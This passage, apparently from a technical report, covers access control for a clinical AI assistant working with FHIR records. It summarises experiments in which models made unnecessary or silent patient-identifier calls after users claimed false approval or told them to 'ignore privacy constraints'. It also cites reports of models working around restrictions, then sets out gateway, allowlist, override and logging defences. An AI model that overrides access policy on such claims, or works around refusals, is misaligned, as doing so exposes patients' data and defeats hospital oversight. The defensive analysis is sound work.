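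Five of the nine tasks were clinical, such as assessing blood sugar control or checking for drug interactions, and needed no identifiers. In the other four, such as confirming a patient's contact details, the answer was itself an identifier. The 100 patient records were synthetic, and each identifier in them was a canary, a made-up value the researchers could search for in the model's answer.

In every run, the model first chose which tools to call, then wrote an answer from the results without making further calls. If it called the identifier tool but no canary appeared in the answer, the researchers counted the run as silent access.

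They varied the system prompt, which gives a model its standing instructions, across four policy strengths:

| Policy | What the system prompt told the model |
|---|---|
| Gather everything | Use every patient-record tool before answering |
| None | Act as an ordinary diagnostic assistant |
| Short instruction | Access identifiers only when strictly necessary |
| Institutional policy | Treat the identifier tool as restricted, under a policy based on the minimum necessary standard |

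The user's message took seven forms. One was a plain request. In the other six, the user claimed to be a senior medical auditor, demanded output in FHIR format, declared an emergency, told the model to ignore privacy constraints, told it to pull up the full chart first, or claimed that a revised protocol had approved every tool call.

The clinical tasks used all seven forms and the identifier tasks used five, which made 22,000 runs per model for each set of wordings. Three models ran with five sets of wordings and two ran with only one, for a total of 374,000 runs.

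The next table covers the clinical tasks in their original wording. The first two numeric columns combine the three policies other than "gather everything".

| Model | Runs with an unnecessary identifier call | Runs with silent access | Silent access under the institutional policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
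| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the system prompt told models to gather everything, the first three made unnecessary calls in 13.8% to 96.9% of runs, while Opus 4.8 still made none. The paper's abstract groups GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 as making no unnecessary calls, but in the detailed results GPT-5.5's rate was 20.9% under "gather everything", 0.51% with no policy, and zero only when a policy restricted access.

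Under the institutional policy, between 48% and 93% of the first three models' unnecessary calls left no identifier in the answer. This is unsurprising, because a good answer about blood sugar doesn't need to include a telephone number. The search for canaries could miss a paraphrased identifier, so the true share may be somewhat lower. A hospital that checks only answers would still miss many of these calls.

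A gateway receives every call but not the task that led to it. To find unnecessary access, someone has to match each call with its task.

### A user's claim of approval

An unsupported claim that a protocol had approved every tool call had the largest effect on all three models. With "gather everything" excluded, the models called the identifier tool in 43% to 76% of clinical runs that contained this claim, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% of runs with a plain request.

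The institutional policy reduced the effect but did not remove it. With the false approval, Qwen3.6-Plus accessed identifiers silently in 191 of 500 runs (38.2%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 60 of 500 (12.0%). GPT-OSS-120b resisted the false approval but accessed identifiers silently in 38 of 500 runs (7.6%) when the user told it to ignore privacy constraints. With a plain request, none of the three models accessed identifiers silently under either restrictive policy. Lee and colleagues print one run in which Qwen wrote in its reasoning that the policy restricted the tool, then treated the user's instruction as overriding the policy.

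Ordinary staff, as well as attackers, can cause a model to make unneeded requests. A hurried clinician might paste in an old instruction that says every tool is approved, and the resulting request would still be properly authorized when it reached the gateway.

The extra access seems to have helped little. Another model graded the clinical answers on a four-point scale, and answers written after an identifier call scored no better overall. If the grades were sound, Lee and colleagues could rule out average improvements above 0.15 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.13 for GPT-OSS-120b and 0.04 for Qwen3.6-Plus. A second grader agreed only moderately with the first, so a small benefit remains possible.

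When the user claimed approval, DeepSeek scored 0.86 points higher with identifiers than without them. A quarter of its answers without identifiers contained only the text of a tool call and no clinical answer. Excluding such failures and empty answers reduced the gap to 0.71, so they explain only part of it.

Policies can also stop a model from requesting data that a task needs. Opus 4.8 had the best record on unnecessary access, but under the short instruction it omitted 15.4% of the required identifier calls, or about 308 of 2,000. A clerk who asked it to confirm a patient's telephone number might not have received the number. A test of clinical tasks alone would have missed these omissions.

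The comparison between models is only a rough guide, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ran with one set of wordings and the models had different reasoning settings. The clinical tools in the experiment also removed every identifier, which is unusual. In FHIR, an Observation normally refers to its patient, and the text of a clinical note may contain names and telephone numbers.

### Three gates before the tool runs

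Since instructions to the model did not stop all unnecessary access, Lee and colleagues tested a gate that checks a proposed call before the tool runs. They collected 5,188 identifier calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the institutional policy, across all five sets of wordings. Of these, 1,356 came from clinical tasks and were unnecessary, and 3,832 came from identifier tasks and were necessary. Each gate judged the same calls:

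| Gate | Unnecessary calls allowed | Necessary calls refused |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.885% (12 calls) | 1.253% (48 calls) |
| Another model, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.574% (22 calls) |
| A fixed rule by task type | 0% | 0% |

Without a gate, 3.72% of the clinical runs had silent access. The gate that used the same model reduced this to about 0.02%, and the other two reduced it to zero.

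These results are a best case, because the researchers gave the two model gates the same criterion they had used to label the tasks. A task needed identifiers if it intrinsically required identity, contact, insurance or record-matching information. The fixed rule read the labels directly, so it would have scored perfectly even if some of them were wrong, and no clinician checked them.

Several other choices limit what the results can predict:

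- Every proposed call came from DeepSeek. Another model might propose unnecessary calls that are harder to recognise.
- The necessary calls came only from plain requests and claimed emergencies. The false refusal rates do not cover a legitimate request that also contains a suspicious claim of approval.
- The experiment included no text planted in retrieved records, and no model tried again after a refusal.

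Planted text could be a particular problem for the model gates, because their input includes the first model's reasoning as well as the user's request. If a planted passage led the first model to treat identifiers as necessary, the judge could receive a persuasive but false explanation in that reasoning.

The advantage of using a second model is also hard to interpret. All 12 unnecessary calls that DeepSeek allowed came from runs in which the user told it to ignore privacy constraints, so the same instruction may have influenced it both when it made the calls and when it judged them. But the second model, Opus 4.8, had made no unnecessary calls itself, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped because it was independent or because it was a better judge.

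Most refusals could still be wrong in normal work if unnecessary calls are rare, just as most of an injection detector's alarms are false because injections are rare. If only one identifier call in 1,000 were unnecessary, a gate with Opus 4.8's error rates would refuse that call and about six necessary ones.

The two model gates, like the judges of clinical errors, need material that a gateway in front of the FHIR server does not receive, so they fit better in the host application. Sending that material to the gateway would copy conversations, which often contain PHI, to another system.

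### Rules for each type of task

A fixed rule works well if a trusted component already knows the type of task. Suppose the assistant has a "Review diabetes" button for doctors and a "Check contact details" button for clerks. The hospital could give each button its own allowlist:

```
task: diabetes-review
  GET [base]/Observation         patient = token's patient
                                 code    = 4548-4
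  GET [base]/MedicationRequest   patient = token's patient

task: contact-check
  GET [base]/Patient             _id       = token's patient
                                 _elements = name,telecom
```

The gateway can apply the rule without interpreting language, because the hospital decided in advance what each task requires. A claim that someone has approved every tool call does not change the result. The rule also avoids the delay of another model call and does not require a second company to process the data.

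The client can use the `_elements` parameter to request only the patient's name and contact details. This makes the rule finer than the one in the experiment, where a call to confirm a telephone number also returned a social security number and a passport number. A server may return more elements than the client requested, so the gateway should check the response.

The rule is only as reliable as the task label. If the developers let the model supply the label, it could write this:

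```json
{
  "name": "get_identifiers",
  "arguments": {
    "patient": "123",
    "task": "contact-check"
  }
}
```

Dr Osei had asked about diabetes, but the rule allows the call if the model labels it a contact check, because contact checks need identifiers. The false claim of approval that misled the model about the tool could also mislead it about the label. The gateway would then be checking whether the model's request matches the label the model gave it.

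The host should set the label when the user presses the button, before the model runs. It can send the label to the authorization server, which can issue a token with scopes that fit the task. The gateway then enforces the rule through its ordinary scope check, and a misled model cannot change the label without obtaining a new token. The component that requests tokens must accept labels only from the host's code.

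A trusted label can still be false. A doctor who is curious about a neighbour can press "Review diabetes", just as the companies in Epic's lawsuit allegedly claimed, falsely, to need records for treatment. The rule limits the doctor to diabetes results, but it cannot check whether the doctor had a valid reason to look.

Clinicians ask many questions that no button covers. If a clinician types "Why is she so tired?", another model could classify the question before the assistant retrieves any records. Text planted in a note could not influence this classification, but the wording of the user's message could. The classifier could also choose too narrow a category, since tiredness may come from anaemia, depression, a thyroid problem or a new medicine.

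### Narrowing access before retrieval

The gates check each call after the model proposes it. A hospital can instead limit what the assistant can retrieve before the model starts searching. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes this as a remedy for "connector overreach", in which an agent reads a whole mailbox although its task concerns one thread. In Tallam's design, a central policy engine uses the agent's plan, chain of delegated authority and earlier actions to restrict which records the agent may retrieve. It can also restrict the agent's tools.

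The simplest control in the identifier experiment would have been to remove the identifier tool from clinical tasks, so that the models could not call it, whatever the user claimed. Lee and colleagues recommend this as the first layer wherever a hospital can classify tasks, with policy instructions and a gate as further layers.

*HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* describes a similar layer between the record system and the model. It limits each request to the minimum necessary records and, where the task allows, removes or replaces identifiers. For the diabetes question, the model could receive results for "Patient A", and the host could add the real name on Dr Osei's screen. The paper still lists excessive disclosure caused by prompt injection as a remaining risk.

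Narrowing what the assistant can retrieve protects against planted instructions in a way that a gate on individual calls does not. If the assistant cannot retrieve old letters during a diabetes review, an instruction planted in one of them never reaches the model. The hospital also avoids asking a judge about dozens of calls.

The weakness of limiting a model to permitted records is that someone has to choose those records before anyone knows what they contain. The choice is easy for a social security number, which cannot change an assessment of blood sugar, but much harder for clinical facts. In the PhysicianBench case of the woman with the adrenal condition, the decisive detail was in a note that a narrow rule might have withheld.

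The evidence for Tallam's design does not show how much useful work narrowing would prevent. In tests of the policy engine's core, delegated authority never grew beyond its limits and each decision took less than ten microseconds, but Tallam has not tested the full system with a live agent. The paper does cite a result for CaMeL, a related defence that derives an agent's permitted steps from the user's request so that retrieved text cannot change them. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. None of those tasks is clinical, so the drop in completed tasks could be quite different in a hospital.

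| Method | Basis for the decision | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule by task type | A task label and a list | Repeated tasks with known needs | A false or overly broad label |
| Model-based judge | The user's request and the proposed call | Free-text requests for identifiers | Misleading text and false refusals |
| Narrowing before retrieval | A set of records chosen in advance | Keeping clearly irrelevant data from the model | Leaving out a fact that turns out to matter |

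For Dr Osei's assistant, the hospital could sensibly use a fixed rule to remove identifiers from clinical tasks and allow fairly broad clinical searches within the open chart. It could exclude especially sensitive categories, such as psychiatric notes, until she approves access. She should give approval on the host's own screen, because the experiments show that a model easily accepts a written claim of approval. If the screen appears too often, though, she may start approving requests without reading them.

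## Refusals, emergencies, logs and routes around the gateway

A gateway's rules apply only to the requests that reach it. Its protection therefore depends on what Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call complete mediation, which means that every access to every protected object is checked for authority. They describe protection as a wall around the object, with a guard at a door in the wall. If a hospital's records can be reached without going through the gateway, they are exposed even if the gateway follows its rules perfectly.

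Complete mediation also applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A technician who routes traffic straight to the FHIR server during an upgrade lets requests bypass the gateway's checks, and may forget to undo the change. Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time. Suppose the gateway checks Dr Osei's token with the authorization server at 10:00 and reuses the result for four minutes. If the hospital revokes her access at 10:01, her assistant can keep reading records until 10:04.

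### Other routes to the same records

| Route | Example | Where the hospital can act |
|---|---|---|
| Direct credentials | An old reporting script still has a password for the FHIR server | Make the server accept connections only from the gateway |
| Software that operates the screen | An agent signs in to the EHR as a clinician and clicks through charts | The EHR's own permissions and logs |
| Unapproved tools | A doctor pastes a discharge letter into a consumer chatbot | An approved alternative, and control over installed software |
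| Copied data | An analytics database holds last night's copy of every record | Separate access rules for each copy |

The hospital can use a network rule to close only the direct route around the gateway. Token passthrough opens a similar gap one hop earlier because it lets a client skip the MCP server.

Developers sometimes have a practical reason to let an agent work through the EHR's screens. Deans reports that Brendan Keeler, at the conference session where Epic discussed its MCP plans, pointed out that such an agent can sometimes carry out steps for which the API has no function. Epic's Seth Howard answered that direct connections can be faster and cheaper to run than software navigating screens on a virtual machine. Both can be right, since a fast connection doesn't help a developer if it lacks a needed function. A gateway that refuses too much has the same effect as an API with missing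 functions. An agent working through the screens has all the rights of the account it uses, and the EHR's log may show only the clinician's name.

Unapproved tools seem to be common. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, 72% of whom reported AI tools or agents going into use without formal IT approval. Imprivata, a digital security company with an interest in the problem, sponsored the survey. The figure counts officials rather than tools, so it does not measure how much patient data was involved.

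One of Bettelheim's cases is from 2024, when a meeting agent from the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. The agent transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. A gateway in front of the FHIR server would have had nothing to inspect, because the agent did not need a connection to a record system.

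### What a refusal should tell the model

People look for other routes when the approved one fails without explanation, so the wording of a refusal matters. In the HTTP standard, Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022, *4xx Client Error*) recommend that an error response include, along with the status code, an explanation of the problem and whether it is temporary or permanent.

| Code | Meaning | Sensible next step | What it may reveal |
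|---|---|---|---|
| 401 | The request lacks valid credentials | Get a new token and try once more | Little, if the gateway checks credentials before it looks up any data |
| 403 | The gateway knows the user but does not permit the request | Stop, or change the request as the explanation allows | That a record exists, if missing records get a 404 |
| 404 | The resource does not exist, or the user may not know that it does | Report that the resource was unavailable | Little, if hidden and missing records get the same response |
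| 429 | The client has sent too many requests | Wait | That a limit exists, and roughly where it lies |

According to MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, signing in again makes no difference after a 403, so a client that mistakes a 403 for a 401 wastes effort. The rule in Queensland Government's *HTTP status references* is to use 403 if the user is allowed to know that the resource exists, and 404 if not.

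The conflict between helpfulness and secrecy is smaller than it seems, because many refusals depend only on the request and the token. Suppose Dr Osei's assistant may search only for HbA1c, and the model asks for every laboratory result. The gateway can be completely open about the reason:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden

{
  "resourceType": "OperationOutcome",
  "issue": [ {
    "severity": "error",
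    "code": "forbidden",
    "diagnostics": "Rule hba1c-search: code must be 4548-4.
      Do not repeat this request unchanged.
      For other tests, ask the user to open the chart."
  } ]
}
```

When the gateway refuses a request because of its form, it would send the same message for any patient, so the message reveals nothing about the patient in question. A message such as "this note is psychiatric" depends on stored data and does reveal something about the patient. A hospital can therefore give exact reasons for refusals based on the form of a request, and a uniform "not found" for those based on what the record contains.

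The OperationOutcome in this example is FHIR's resource for errors and warnings. Canada Health Infoway's *HTTP Status Codes* calls for one with both 401 and 403 responses, but developers can't rely on every server to supply it. In *Is an OperationOutcome expected with a 401/403?*, Toonstra (2021) quotes a FHIR rule that requires one whenever a search fails, then notes that another part of the specification does not always require it.

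A FHIR server can also return a success code when it has not applied every search parameter. InteliChart's server, for example, returns code 200 with a warning in the body if it does not support a parameter. An MCP server that reads only the code would treat the results as if the parameter had been applied, so it needs to read the body as well and pass any warning to the model.

### Retries

After a 429, the client should wait and send the same request again. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) allows the response to include a `Retry-After` header with the waiting time. The MCP server's ordinary code can handle the retry without involving the model. If the model handles it instead, each attempt requires another model call, and the model may try something different.

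Repeating a write is riskier. Suppose the assistant orders 40 mEq of potassium for patient 123 and the connection drops before the response arrives, so the order may or may not exist. If the MCP server sends the same POST again, the patient could end up with two orders totaling 80 mEq. FHIR's conditional create avoids this on servers that support it. The MCP server gives each order its own identifier, and the FHIR server creates the order only if none with that identifier exists. Without that feature, the MCP server should search for the order before it tries again.

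A refusal for lack of permission needs a different approach, because a model can reword its request in ways that a fixed program would not. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that models sometimes work around a restriction instead of stopping. An allowlist should refuse the reworded requests too, but the gateway should still act on repeated refusals. It could count them for each user and client, and after three in a few minutes refuse everything from that assistant until the clinician has looked at what it was trying to do. The threshold needs testing on real work, since a model may legitimately need a few attempts to get a search right.

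### An empty list of allergies

Suppose Dr Osei asks whether patient 123 has any allergies, and the assistant receives an empty list. At least three different events can produce it:

| What happened | What the assistant can safely report |
|---|---|
| Nobody recorded an allergy | The search found no entries |
| The gateway withheld an entry | The search found no entries, but some may be hidden |
| The search failed and the MCP server turned the error into an empty list | The assistant could not check |

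None of these supports the statement "she has no allergies". FHIR can record that explicitly with an AllergyIntolerance resource whose code means "no known allergy". An assistant should report the absence of allergies only if it finds such an entry, and should give the entry's date.

An empty response protects privacy by hiding whether the gateway withheld anything, but a prescriber needs to know that an entry might be missing. The gateway can keep that protection and still warn the model, if it attaches the same notice to every list from that connection, whether or not it removed anything. FHIR has an issue code, `suppressed`, for information that a server withheld or may have withheld because of access rules:

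```json
{
  "resourceType": "Bundle",
  "type": "searchset",
  "total": 0,
  "entry": [ {
    "search": { "mode": "outcome" },
    "resource": {
      "resourceType": "OperationOutcome",
      "issue": [ {
        "severity": "warning",
        "code": "suppressed",
        "diagnostics": "This connection omits restricted records.
          The list may be incomplete."
      } ]
    }
  } ]
}
```

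If the notice came only with lists the gateway had shortened, it would confirm that patient 123 has a hidden entry. But clinicians may stop reading a notice that comes with every list. The host can reduce this risk by displaying it only where a gap could be dangerous, such as next to allergies and current medicines.

Some systems let users see that a restricted item exists. Orion Health's *working with privacy* describes an API whose responses contain different links depending on the user's level of access to each item in a patient's list. A clinician can learn from these links that an item needs further permission, which is useful in treatment but unsuitable when the item's existence must be kept secret.

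It is usually safest not to filter allergies, although they can reveal sensitive information. For example, an allergy to abacavir, an HIV drug, suggests that the patient has been treated for HIV. A hospital that hides such entries should stop the assistant from drafting prescriptions and send the clinician to the full chart.

The gateway also has to leave hidden entries out of totals. Health Intersections' *Security Appliances and FHIR Servers* (2019) describes a patient with two hospital stays, one of them psychiatric, and a user who is not allowed to know about the psychiatric one. When the client requests a list of stays, the gateway removes that entry and changes the total from 2 to 1. If the client requests only the number of stays, the server returns 2 and no entries for the gateway to inspect. The gateway must then either run the full search itself to correct the number or refuse the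 request. Health Intersections concludes that the FHIR server needs its own access rules, because a gateway alone would end up prohibiting many standard queries.

### When the gateway is down

A gateway that fails closed stops all requests when it breaks. One that fails open lets them through unchecked.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours a gateway that fails closed. They argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to end in a refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in one that excludes access may go unnoticed because it lets requests through. Similarly, if the gateway fails closed during an outage, clinicians call the help desk within minutes, but if it fails open, every assistant seems to work normally while no rule applies.

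But Saltzer and Schroeder also call it a security violation when an intruder keeps an authorized user from reaching information. Anyone who can crash a gateway that fails closed can do this, and in a hospital a missing record can injure a patient. The gateway for Dr Osei's assistant should still fail closed, because she can open the chart herself. That holds only if the EHR's own screens do not depend on the same gateway, which the hospital can test by switching the gateway off during a planned exercise. A system with no such fallback needs a second gateway with the same rules, so that one failure does not force a choice between no access and unchecked access.

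More often, the gateway keeps running but loses something it relies on. The hospital should decide in advance what happens in each case:

| What fails | What the gateway can no longer do | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The authorization server | Look up the patient behind a token | Reuse recent answers until those tokens expire, then refuse |
| The shared list of patients opened that day | Enforce the cap of 40 | Allow only patients already open, and refuse new ones |
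| The injection detector | Scan notes for planted text | Deliver notes but refuse writes |
| The log store | Save its records centrally | Keep them locally, and refuse requests before the space runs out |

The first response weakens complete mediation, because a revoked token may keep working for a few more minutes. With five-minute tokens, that is a small and acceptable risk for keeping the gateway running through a short fault.

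### Emergency override

Dr Osei has already reached the cap of 40 patients a day when patient 456 arrives unconscious in the emergency department. The rule blocks the assistant's next search even though the need is genuine.

Hospitals handle such cases with an emergency override, often called "break the glass", which gives an identified clinician access beyond the usual rules and triggers a later review. HL7's *FHIR Security* lists it among the things access control designers must consider. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares fail-safe defaults to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. An override should likewise be available only to known staff and only in an emergency.

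For patient 456, it could run as follows:

1. The gateway refuses the search and states that an override is available.
2. The host shows Dr Osei a screen with the patient's name. She confirms her identity and gives a reason.
3. The authorization server issues a token that covers patient 456 only, allows reading but not writing, and expires within an hour.
4. The gateway exempts this token from the daily cap, applies its other checks as usual and marks each request as an override.
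5. A privacy officer reviews the access on the next working day.

The model should have no tool for declaring an emergency. In tests by Lee and colleagues, several models acted on a user's unsupported claim of approval, and a model that could declare emergencies might do so for equally poor reasons. Lee and colleagues still want a person to be able to override a refused call, provided that person vouches for the override and the system logs it, because a hard block with no override may encourage people to get around it.

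The screen in the second step discourages misuse even though it blocks nobody. Saltzer and Schroeder call this kind of rule a prescript. Someone must follow it before getting access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement about whether the access is needed.

Later review is a weaker safeguard than refusal. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a tactical plan, which its owners can replace if they learn that someone has seen it, but a patient can't replace a diagnosis that a neighbour has read. Review also takes staff time. If 1,000 clinicians each used the override once in 20 working days, the hospital would have 50 cases a day to review, which would take just over four hours at five minutes each. A hospital that can't spare the time should first find out which rule causes most of the overrides and fix it.

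### What the log must hold

An investigator who asks months later why someone opened patient 123's results needs more than a list of web addresses. For the HbA1c search, the gateway could record:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 December 2026, 10:00:30 UTC | The order of events |
| User | dr-osei | The person responsible |
| Client | chart-mcp-server | Whether software made the request |
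| Patient | 123 | A way to find every access to her record |
| Query | Observation, code 4548-4, since 5 December 2024 | What the client asked for |
| Decision | Allowed | Whether data left the server |
| Rule | hba1c-search, version 7 | The reason for the decision, after the rules have changed |
| Stated purpose | Treatment, task "diabetes-review", set by the host | A claim to compare with the appointment book |
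| Result | 8 Observations | How much the client received |
| Request number | 7c2e-4410 | The link to other systems' logs |

FHIR has a standard resource, AuditEvent, for log entries. The gateway should log refusals too, because a series of refusals may be the only sign that an assistant has been misled. Lee and colleagues recommend recording each tool call with its purpose and task. A reviewer could then find silent access, where an assistant fetched identifiers that never appeared in its answer.

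The FHIR server keeps its own log, which may be less informative than the gateway's. Health Intersections points out that if the gateway forwards requests under its own credential, the server doesn't receive the user's identity and can't record it. The gateway can pass on a signed token with the user's identity if the server is set up to trust it. At a minimum, both systems should record the same request number and keep their clocks synchronised.

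The log needs protection. HL7 considers web server logs as sensitive as the health records, even if they contain only URLs. A search for patient 123's HIV viral load reveals something about her even without the result. Sending search parameters in the request body keeps them out of the URL, but the remaining log entries still describe her care. Few people should be able to read the log. Gateway administrators should not be able to change it, because, as Saltzer and Schroeder warn, a clever attacker can undo stored evidence of tampering.

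Even in a complete, unaltered log, the recorded purpose is only what the host or the user stated. The entry does not show whether Dr Osei read the results, how the model interpreted them, or whether her question or a planted sentence led to the search. To find out what led to the search, an investigator needs the conversation, which the host holds and may have deleted.

Someone may have opened a record even if the gateway's log has no entry for it. The hospital can look for requests that bypassed the gateway by comparing its log with the FHIR server's. If the gateway forwarded 10,200 requests in a day and the FHIR server answered 10,240, then 40 may have arrived by another route, and the missing request numbers identify them. This comparison reveals a forgotten script that has its own password for the server, but not an agent that works through the EHR's screens, a query on last night's copy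 of the database, or a discharge letter that a doctor has pasted into a chatbot.
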